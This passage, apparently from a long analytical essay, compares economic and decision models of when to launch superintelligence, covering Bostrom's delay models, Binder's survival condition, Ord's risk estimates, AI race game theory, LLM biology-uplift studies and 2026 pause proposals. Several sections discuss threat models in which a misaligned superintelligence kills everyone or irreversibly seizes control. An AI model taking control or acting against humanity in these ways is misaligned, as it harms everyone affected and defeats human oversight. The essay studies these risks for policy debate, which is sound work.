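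Safety tests also change how long developers should pause. In Bostrom's testing model, where the initial risk is unknown, developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. In the scenario just described, the best fixed pause is 1.5 years and the average risk at launch is 15.1%. With tests, the average pause doubles to three years and the risk drops to 11.5%. Developers launch a system that was nearly safe from the start after about five months on average, and one that was almost certain to kill everyone after 5.6 years. If AGI were available today, tests would shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2. The average risk would rise slightly, but people would be better off overall.

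Bostrom adds that none of this implies any particular policy, since nobody controls the date and a badly run pause could make matters worse.

### Whether a launch would end ageing

In all these models, mortality falls on the day of a successful launch, but real medicine takes longer. Bostrom acknowledges this delay for systems just short of AGI, whose discoveries would have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of patients. He doesn't apply it to superintelligence.

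Experience with AI-designed drugs suggests that he should. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the drug's target and the molecule itself, and had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months. The first volunteers took it in 2021. In June 2025 the company and its collaborators published the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients, in which lung capacity rose on the highest dose and fell on placebo. The result was promising, but larger trials still lay ahead. AI had sped up the drug's design much more than its testing.

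A therapy that stopped ageing might be quicker to test, because small effects are one reason trials are slow. Among a thousand 70-year-olds, around 20 die in a year. If a treatment gave them the death rate of 20-year-olds, perhaps one would die, and doctors would notice the difference within a year or two. Rare or late side effects would take longer to find.

Such a lag barely changes Bostrom's conclusion, though. If the cure reaches people ten years after a successful launch, and they die at the old rate until then, the best delay in the running example rises from 8.1 months to about nine. Postponing the launch by a year still postpones the cure by a year, so waiting does nearly as much harm as before.

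How well the cure works matters much more, because the argument for an early launch needs a nearly complete cure for ageing, though not a fast one. If people lived for ever after a launch, the best delay would be about five months instead of eight, so it makes little difference whether the right figure is 1,400 years or a million. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the best delay would be almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would have to be about 6%.

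### Longer lives without superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that the choice between gambling on AI now and never having its benefits is a false dichotomy. They list other ways to help people who are ill or dying. Biomedical researchers can keep developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines, and narrow AI, built for one kind of task, can help them. The drug rentosertib supports this point, since nobody needed a superintelligence to design it. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest preserving the brains of people who die until medicine can revive them.

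Bostrom agrees that such advances would change the answer. He writes that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. People would face the old death rate for five years and a tenth of it for the next 45, so the whole wait would carry about the same risk of death as nine and a half years do now. A reliable forecast of the breakthrough would lower the expected risk of waiting even before the breakthrough happened. In the running example, halving mortality raises the best delay from eight months to 6.6 years. If medicine alone achieved everything that superintelligence could, and people cared only about length of life, there would be no reason to launch at any positive risk.

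The multiphase model is less sensitive to this. In the scenario with AGI five years away, Bostrom assumes that mortality falls to the 20-year-old's level as soon as AGI exists. The best pause then grows from 3.6 months to 1.3 years, or to 3.2 years if people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. The pause grows no further because the windfall is over by then and discounting makes people impatient even when they are in no danger. If mortality doubled instead, the best pause would still be 3.6 months.

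Several readers on LessWrong complained that the paper never estimates how likely these other routes are. One pointed out that it models safety progress in great detail but treats medical progress as a side case. This is a serious gap, because few of the model's inputs affect the answer as much as mortality does. Bostrom replied that advances in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline, but that progress has so far been slow and the treatments might be too expensive to help most of the world. He added that if AI short of superintelligence could speed up this work, that would be another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

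He thinks there is a decent chance that current brain preservation methods already work and have done for decades, yet almost nobody signs up. If half the people who died before a launch could count on revival after it, the best delay in the running example would be about seven years. The share is now close to zero, so a realistic no-action forecast doesn't include revival for most people. Changing that could take less effort than most medical breakthroughs, since the main obstacle may be persuading people to sign up.

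### What counts as doom

The models treat doom as a single event that kills everyone or no one. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could more generally mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. He also thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everybody. He writes that the tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be higher than 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%.

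The tolerable probability of misalignment generally reaches 100% only if a misaligned launch kills nobody or if the survivors share in its benefits, for example by being cured of ageing. If the launch killed half of humanity and left the rest with the 40 years of life they already had left, the tolerable probability would be 98.6%. The survivors might also be worse off than before. One critic on LessWrong thought it quite likely that a small group would use superintelligence to enslave everyone else for ever. The models do not include such an outcome, because death is the worst that can happen in them.

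Another reader used the footnote to argue against the whole approach. If only the expected fraction matters, then a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that deal monstrous. By the same reasoning, launching at the best date in the running example is equivalent to killing 1.5 billion people so that the other 6.5 billion can have long lives. The reader added that for anyone who cares about future generations, the original gamble is even worse than the deal, because the deal leaves survivors who could have descendants.

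Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The first reply takes continued progress as the baseline and treats a launch as merely allowing it, which is too favourable a description of switching on a machine that may kill everyone. A better answer might be that we accept such trade-offs when few people die. For example, a mass vaccination programme may be almost certain to kill a few people and save thousands. The equivalence therefore doesn't refute the model, but it does show that adding up life-years leaves out something most people care about once the dead number in the billions.

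### Whether life-years measure what people want

Häggström doubts that people want what Bostrom's models maximize. He writes that an average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would more likely think he was crazy for asking. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, though a believable one.

If he is right, ordinary risk aversion can't be the explanation. A person who refuses even a 1% risk in exchange for 1,400 years must value those years at most about 1% more than the 40 they already expect. Perhaps they don't believe the offer, or don't want to live that long. Bostrom considers a version of the second idea, which he calls the "full cup", on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. He admits that this view would make the best delay significantly longer, but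 he rejects it because he thinks we mistake the illness and loneliness of old age for a lack of value in the years themselves. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people are reluctant to give up the time they have, but it is weaker evidence of how large a risk they would take for another thousand years.

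People may also refuse because they care about more than their own survival. In a comment on Bostrom's LessWrong post, Jan Kulveit mentioned wanting one's children to have happy lives and wanting the world not to end. Bostrom answered that love for children favours waiting, while love for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel out. No similar concern offsets the wish for the world not to end, which he left for the impersonal analysis. Häggström objects that people alive now have this wish, so a model of what existing people want should include it, even if the model gives no weight to future people for their own sake.

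One reader worked out how much difference this would make by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the running example, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, still expect to live for just over 1,000 years, and face a risk of about 6% at launch. People willing to give up half would wait about 38 years and face a risk below 0.4%. The conclusion that we should hurry therefore holds only if people are almost entirely indifferent to what happens after them. Bostrom can fairly reply that voters and governments often behave as if they were, for instance when they borrow heavily at the expense of later generations, though a society that borrows too much may still care a great deal about avoiding extinction.

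### A failed launch kills the same people

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could cure the diseases of ageing far sooner than we could without one. They write that delay would lead to more deaths, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people." A cancer patient who dies in 2030 during the delay loses nothing from it if a superintelligence launched in 2029 would have killed her anyway.

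This is correct, and Bostrom's formula already allows for it, since it counts a death before launch as the loss of a long life only in proportion to the chance that the launch would have succeeded. About 62 million people die in a year. A launch at the start of that year would save about 50 million of them on average if the risk were 20%, and about three million if it were 95%. The disagreement is over the size of the risk, which a count of daily deaths can't settle. People who say that each day of delay loses 170,000 lives are assuming that the launch would go well.

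At the risks Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, the timing model comes out closer to their side than its reputation suggests. Suppose the risk is 95% today and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now would give people 70 expected years, which is more than the 40 they would get if nobody ever launched. Waiting fifteen and a half years would give them 787. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the best delay would be 31 years. (The table in the LessWrong version of the paper has 14.3, which a reader identified as a mistake.)

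The two sides do disagree if safety research makes no progress at all. The model then recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk, because 70 years is more than 40, and never launching at 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "madness" to accept that superintelligence would probably kill us all and go ahead regardless. They think that even people who are already dying would do better with some combination of medical research and brain preservation. For a patient with a year to live, a launch with a 95% risk offers a 5% chance of survival, and medical research is unlikely to produce a cure in time. If she thinks only of herself, whether she should prefer the launch depends on whether a preserved brain has more than a 5% chance of revival, which nobody knows.

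## The assumption that other technologies threaten us anyway

An engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an invention nobody has thought of yet might kill everyone at once while humanity waits for superintelligence. Bostrom includes this danger in his baseline. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid wars, counter new bioweapons and foresee the consequences of large decisions, so delay leaves humanity without its protection for longer. This gives even people who care mainly about humanity's long future a reason to hurry.

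The forecast is more realistic than assuming stasis, because halting one technology doesn't halt the rest of the world. The online essay *Safe stasis fallacy* borrows Lewis Anslow's example of nuclear power. Its opponents weren't campaigning for coal, but delaying nuclear power led to more coal use because the pressure for economic growth continued.

### The best date if only survival counts

In 2021 Binder published a model of this trade-off that Bostrom describes as minimalist. It assumes that a successful launch ends all danger of extinction, that a failed one kills everyone, and that nothing matters except which of these happens. If h is the yearly hazard of extinction from causes other than AI, the chance that humanity is still here after t years is e^(−ht). If p(t) is the risk that a launch at that time fails, the chance of a good outcome is

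W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting a little longer exposes humanity to the hazard h, but an extinction during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. The cost per year is therefore h × (1 − p). The benefit is the fall in the launch risk, which is r × p if the risk declines at a steady rate r. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

r × p = h × (1 − p), or p/(1 − p) = h/r

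The left side is the chance that a launch fails divided by the chance that it succeeds. Humanity should wait until these odds of failure fall to the background hazard divided by the rate of safety progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same balance to decide when a pause is worthwhile.

In the running example, r is 0.105. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is in 29 years, when the odds have fallen to about 1 to 105, a risk of 0.9%. If the hazard is 1% a year, the best time is in about eight years, at a risk of 8.7%. Launching today is best only if the hazard is above 2.6% a year.

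| Years of delay | Chance of a good outcome, hazard 0.1% a year | Chance of a good outcome, hazard 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 90.7% | 84.4% |
| 20 | 95.6% | 79.9% |
| 29 | 96.2% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 95.0% | 60.6% |
| Never launch | 0% | 0% |

A wrong estimate of the hazard can lead to a considerably worse plan. Waiting 29 years when the hazard is really 1% is ten percentage points worse than the best plan, and waiting only eight years when it is really 0.1% is between five and six points worse.

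The bottom row follows from assuming that the hazard never goes away. At 0.1% a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting 693 years and no chance of lasting forever, so launching at some point is better than never launching, as long as the launch has some chance of success. Launching today offers an 80% chance of success, so however fast safety improves, nobody should wait so long that the chance of surviving the wait drops below 80%. That limit is 223 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, and 22 years at 1%.

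This result depends on a value judgement as well as a forecast. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average without superintelligence, but the model assigns those years no value. If safety research made no progress, launching immediately would be optimal in the model even at a 99% risk of extinction. Someone who values another thousand years of ordinary human history could reasonably refuse to launch at that risk.

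Binder also notes that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it puts its risk of destruction in a nuclear war at 1% a year, it will launch its AI when the risk to everyone has fallen to 8.7%, although humanity as a whole should wait until that risk is 0.9%. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase existential risk, by making a launch safe enough for such a government but not for everyone else. The model supports this worry only if, without the technique, something would have stopped the government from launching. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, and the government launches at once. Without the technique, it would have waited three years and launched at 8.7%, a slightly higher risk.

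### If a launch leaves the other dangers in place

Binder's reason for hurrying is that a successful launch makes humanity safe. If a successful launch left the yearly danger to humanity unchanged, launching sooner would protect nobody, and waiting would only make the launch safer. Someone who cared only about survival would then have no best launch date, because waiting longer would always be better, just as if the world without AI were perfectly safe.

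More generally, if a launch removes a share f of the background hazard, the condition becomes p/(1 − p) = f × h/r. In the running example with a hazard of 0.1%, a wait of 36 years would be justified if superintelligence removed half of the hazard, and 51 years if it removed a tenth. People who argue for haste by listing the dangers humanity faces therefore have to show that superintelligence would remove them. It plausibly would for an engineered virus, which better detection and vaccines could contain. This is less obvious for nuclear war, because the governments that own the weapons would have to accept the superintelligence's help.

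### Why one model gives 29 years and another eight months

The best delay in the running example is 29 years in Binder's model and eight months in Bostrom's life-expectancy model. Adding other dangers to the baseline is always a reason to hurry, so it does not explain the longer delay. The two models differ in their forecast and in what they value. Bostrom counts the years of life that existing people can expect, while Binder counts only humanity's chance of reaching a safe future.

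We can separate the two changes by adding an extinction hazard to the mortality rate in Bostrom's formula, because people who die in a pandemic lose the same years of life whether or not everyone else dies too.

| What happens without a launch | Best delay for life expectancy | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths only | 8.1 months | No best date |
| Ordinary deaths and a 0.1% yearly extinction hazard | 4.4 months | 29 years |
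| Ordinary deaths and a 1% yearly extinction hazard | None | 8 years |

The wait gets shorter down either column, as the forecast changes, and longer across a row, as the value standard changes. For someone who counts life-years, a hazard of 0.1% hardly matters beside the 2.5% of people who die each year in Bostrom's model. If we use the real death rate of about 0.8%, the hazard cuts the best delay from 10.8 years to 9.6. For someone who counts only survival, ordinary deaths don't count, and the same 0.1% is the only reason to launch at any particular time. A debate about whether to wait eight months or three decades is therefore mostly about what to value, even if both sides argue about pandemics.

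### Where the 0.1% comes from

The best-known estimates of these dangers are in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which gives the chances that they will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses these estimates to examine whether a later superintelligence would be safer.

| Source of danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
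| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, "unforeseen" dangers and "other" dangers add up to about 8% a century, or just under 0.1% a year. The last two make up more than three-fifths of that. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the more familiar dangers of nuclear war, climate change and natural causes together at about 0.003% a year, and concludes that if they were the only concern, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much accumulated danger. In the running example, the best delay at that hazard rate is 62 years.

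The evidence for these figures is uneven. Humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which provides a long record for estimating natural risk. No such record exists for engineered pandemics, and none is possible for unforeseen inventions. Ord offers his numbers as personal judgements and warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In the running example, that uncertainty alone means the best delay could be between about 19 and 40 years. Other forecasters disagree with him by far more. Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports a tournament in which specialists put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%, and generalists with strong forecasting records put it at 0.01%.

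A total for the century also doesn't show when the danger arrives. Most of Ord's 8% concerns technologies that don't exist yet, so today's hazard is probably lower than the century's average and will rise later. If most of the danger comes late in the century, there is less reason to rush AI development now. In the running example, the best delay is 30 years if a risk of 8.4% a century is spread evenly, but 37 years if the annual risk starts low and grows by 3% a year to give the same total.

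The threat from other technologies could still be a reason to build superintelligence before they arrive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers this argument, using a 10% risk from AI and an 8% risk from the other technologies. If AI comes first, an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from the other technologies, so the total risk is 10%. If the other technologies come first, humanity has to survive them and then AI, so the total risk is about 17%.

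But building AI earlier leaves less time to make it safe. In the running example, launching today carries a 20% risk. Suppose that any delay, however short, exposed humanity to the whole 8%. Waiting would still be safer if it lasted more than about four years, because by then the launch risk would have fallen to 13%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* instead recommends what Bostrom called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Slowing synthetic biology, for instance, would change the order in which the technologies arrive without reducing the time available for AI safety. This approach, however, requires international coordination that may be hard to achieve.

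### What growth is worth

Economists have also asked how much danger people should accept in return for growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones analysed this question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). His baseline includes ordinary deaths and ordinary growth, but no extinction risk from anything except AI.

In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", but they show how the trade-off works. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them and extra consumption becomes less so. The best choice in the model is to keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual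 consumption, because ten is the growth rate divided by the risk.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines, which economists measure with a coefficient, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If it is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the last, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all at either value of γ, because a year of life is already worth more than five times annual consumption.

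Jones's second model is closer to a launch, since society takes the whole risk at once. In the model, consumption without AI grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
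| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For anyone with γ at 2 or above, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". The same reasoning applies to protection from other technologies. If we add a 0.1% yearly extinction hazard to his baseline and assume that AI removes it, the tolerable risk in the first column rises from 4.9% to 9.6% with γ at 2, and from 1.9% to 6.6% with γ at 3. Leaving other dangers out of the baseline therefore lowers the risk that Jones's models justify, although the models also leave out the option of waiting for a safer launch.

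### Whether faster progress is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, further progress can also reduce risk, by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society rich enough to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Whenever growth is slower than that, speeding it up would make people both richer and safer.

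Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin by supposing that the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity has to pass through each level of technology, and the danger at each level is the hazard multiplied by the time spent there, so moving twice as fast halves the danger. Stopping is the worst choice, since a constant hazard eventually destroys any civilization. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 state. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

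This helps only if technology eventually makes the world safer, and wealth might be why it does. A poor society accepts the dangers of new technology because it gains so much from it, but as it grows richer, it has less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, as pollution often does when countries develop, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one economic model of this pattern, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, which puts a ceiling on wellbeing.

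They illustrate this with a catastrophe risk that is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then falls. In this example, humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. If all technology suddenly advanced by ten years, humanity would skip the risk from those years, and that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of this argument tied existential risk to consumption, when new technology is the more likely source of the worst dangers. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to meet this objection by letting the hazard rise with technology itself. They still assume that governments choose the best possible safety policy given how much they care about the future, but they accept that bad policy could weaken or even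 reverse their result.

Their model of state risk is also of little use for assessing the launch of superintelligence, which is a transition risk. When they instead model risk as coming from developing something new, the effect of speed is ambiguous. If each experiment carries the same risk however many run at once, going faster doesn't change the total risk. Faster development can be safer if one safety measure protects against many experiments at once, as monitoring waste water for new diseases does, but not if every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

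The basic result also holds only if all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve only with calendar time while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Similarly, safety research in the running example takes the same number of years whatever the launch date, so bringing a launch forward from ten years' time to today raises its risk from 7% to 20%. That increase of 13 points is far larger than the 0.7 points gained from the ten-year leap. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, nonetheless cites the 2024 paper to support the view that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The paper offers much better support for general economic growth than for speeding up one dangerous technology.

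### AI as a source of the other dangers

AI short of superintelligence may make pandemics and wars more likely, particularly by helping people build biological weapons. But people who argue for hurrying treat these dangers as existing whether or not anyone develops AI.

The evidence for this is mixed. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

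However, answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The language model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The trial is reassuring about the models of summer 2025 but less so about the much stronger ones released since.

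If AI does increase these dangers, a forecast of what happens without AI shouldn't include the increase. Someone who cites AI-assisted pandemics as a reason to hurry is counting a risk of developing AI as part of the baseline risk without it. This mistake matters most for Bostrom's advice to move quickly to AGI and pause just before full deployment, because the most capable systems short of superintelligence would already exist during that pause.

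Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year if AI stays at today's level, but 1% a year once AGI exists. Under Binder's condition, developers who have reached AGI should launch within eight years instead of 29. The urgency would be real, but they would have created it by building AGI. If safety research went equally fast on both paths, humanity would have a 96% chance of a good outcome if developers stopped at today's level and launched after 29 years, compared with 84% if they reached AGI today and launched after eight.

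Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, but this would make up the difference only if research then removed about 65% of the remaining risk each year instead of 10%. In his illustration, progress is that fast for only the first 3.6 months. The comparison would favour AGI more if developers kept it away from the public, or used it to improve vaccines and disease detection before anyone could misuse it.

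Superintelligence could add to the danger even if it did what its owners wanted. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the best-known economic case for faster progress, nevertheless thinks the main threat from superintelligence is that it will give many people cheap access to new weapons of mass destruction, according to Faster, please!. In that case, a successful launch would end the other dangers only if whoever controlled the system also stopped everyone else from using it to build weapons. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that a world in which anyone could cause a catastrophe might need universal surveillance or much better global coordination. Some people would not consider universal surveillance a good outcome, so by their standard a launch is less likely to succeed than humanity is to survive it.

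## The assumption that someone else will build it

People who expect a rival to build superintelligence often include it in their forecast of what happens if they hold back, because it could kill everyone just as an engineered virus could. Unlike a virus or an asteroid, this danger comes from other people who are making the same decision, so what happens if "we" don't build superintelligence depends on who "we" are. If one company stops, its competitors carry on, and if a national government stops every company on its territory, foreign companies carry on. If all governments act together, there may be no launch.

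In the running example, suppose a less careful rival will be ready in a year, and its launch would be a fifth more dangerous than a launch by the leading company on the same date.

| Who holds back | What happens | Risk that the launch kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The leading company launches today | 20% |
| The leading company, for almost a year | It launches just before the rival is ready | 18% |
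| The leading company, for good | The rival launches after a year | 21.6% |
| Everyone, for ten years | The leading company launches after ten years | 7.0% |
| Everyone, for good | No launch | 0% |

The leading company can choose only among the first three rows. The company is right that quitting would raise the risk, but that doesn't mean it should launch today, because it can first use its lead to make the system safer. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead" in a 2026 essay on slowing AI. A government with authority over both companies can choose any row. It shouldn't treat the rival's launch as part of its baseline, because it can prevent that launch.

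### Why a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma

Carlsmith uses a simple example to show that the AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, although people often describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither defected. In Carlsmith's example, two countries are able to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if your rival does, and an eventual 10% if neither rushes. Building first therefore lowers the risk by ten percentage points if your rival is going to rush, but raises it by forty if your rival is going to hold back.

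This is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does better hunting the stag if the other will, and the hare if not. It is stable for both to hunt the stag or for both to hunt hares, because neither hunter gains by switching alone.

Whether Carlsmith's example is a stag hunt depends on how much each side minds losing. Suppose a world run by your country is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a world in which neither side rushed is worth halfway between your country running the world and your rival running it. Suppose also that you finish first if you rush. The table shows how confident you would need to be that your rival will hold back for holding back to be your better choice.

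| Value of a world run by the rival | Value of a shared world | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 50 | 75 | 63% |
| 20 | 60 | 91% |
| 0 | 50 | Holding back is never better |

Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction should hold back even if the rival will probably rush. But someone who thinks the rival's rule would be as bad as extinction should rush whatever the rival does, and if both sides think this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The case for racing therefore depends on what people think of the rival's government as well as on how dangerous AI is.

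In the middle rows, predicting a race can help cause one. If American officials keep saying that China will never slow down, Chinese officials have reason to expect the United States to rush, and therefore reason to rush too. Both forecasts then come true, although both countries might have held back if each had expected the other to. Carlsmith points out that a country that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless, and may see no reason to sign an agreement. He doesn't claim that the incentives favour restraint without one.

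### Why firms race towards a disaster they would share

Companies may race to build AGI even when they expect it to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed, which makes them more likely to reach AGI first. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

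In an invented example, five equally matched firms are racing to build AGI, and there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 200. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, so the expected value of reaching AGI is 60 − 80, or −20. But a firm that drops out can expect −80, because it still bears the risk of catastrophe, while a firm that stays in can expect −68, because it also has a one-in-five chance of winning.

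*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the starker conclusion that even a much larger catastrophe would deter nobody, because the catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff and so cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy. This holds only if a firm's own choice has no effect on the risk. The size of the catastrophe does matter to a firm large enough to change its probability. In the invented example, a firm would do better to leave if its departure cut the chance of catastrophe by more than six percentage points, or by more than 0.6 points if the catastrophe were ten times as large.

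In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other. Each improves its technology at a constant speed until it chooses to stop for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Developing better technology risks a disaster that ends all profits, but using existing technology is safe. A firm wants to continue as long as its profits would grow faster than the disaster's hazard rate if its rival stood still.

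In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, better technology raises a firm's profits by 30% per period if market shares are fixed. Both firms then stop when the hazard rate reaches 30%, by which time the chance that a disaster has occurred is 22%. If better technology also attracts the rival's customers, further progress seems to raise a firm's profits by 80% per period. The firms can then race until the hazard rate reaches 80%, with a 78% chance of disaster along the way. Neither gains customers, because the other keeps up. Fudenberg and Koh show that the race can go as far as it would if a firm persistently and mistakenly believed that its rival was about to stop, but no further.

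That limit depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If detection is too slow, both firms may race until disaster is certain. Trust matters too, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster, and when it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or never stop. Faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

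In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, pause and resume. The model assumes that danger arises whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, which progresses at a fixed speed. Firms race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety research, without any agreement, if it is high. In between, either can happen, as in a stag hunt. Suppose racing would increase both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety research advances at half the speed of a race. Keeping pace with safety research is then more profitable for both once the hazard of racing exceeds 10% a year. That threshold is far too high for everyone else, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

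### Proposals to slow down in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause as it prepared to go public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* asks only for the option to slow down or pause. The company expects it would use this option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argues that a pause by one company would accomplish much less, mainly changing who was in front. It also warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could inherit the lead.

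In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same period, Amodei called for mandatory third-party safety tests and a government power to block dangerous models, but not for a slowdown. By September he was advocating "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

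The most detailed plans come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* then considers what the United States could do alone. It offers four options:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models;
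- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research;
- a limit on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors.

The group prefers the risk limit if governments can run it well, because the limit slows companies only when slowing down makes them safer. The group admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk. In its example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly seizes control. The risk limit reduces that chance to about 40%.

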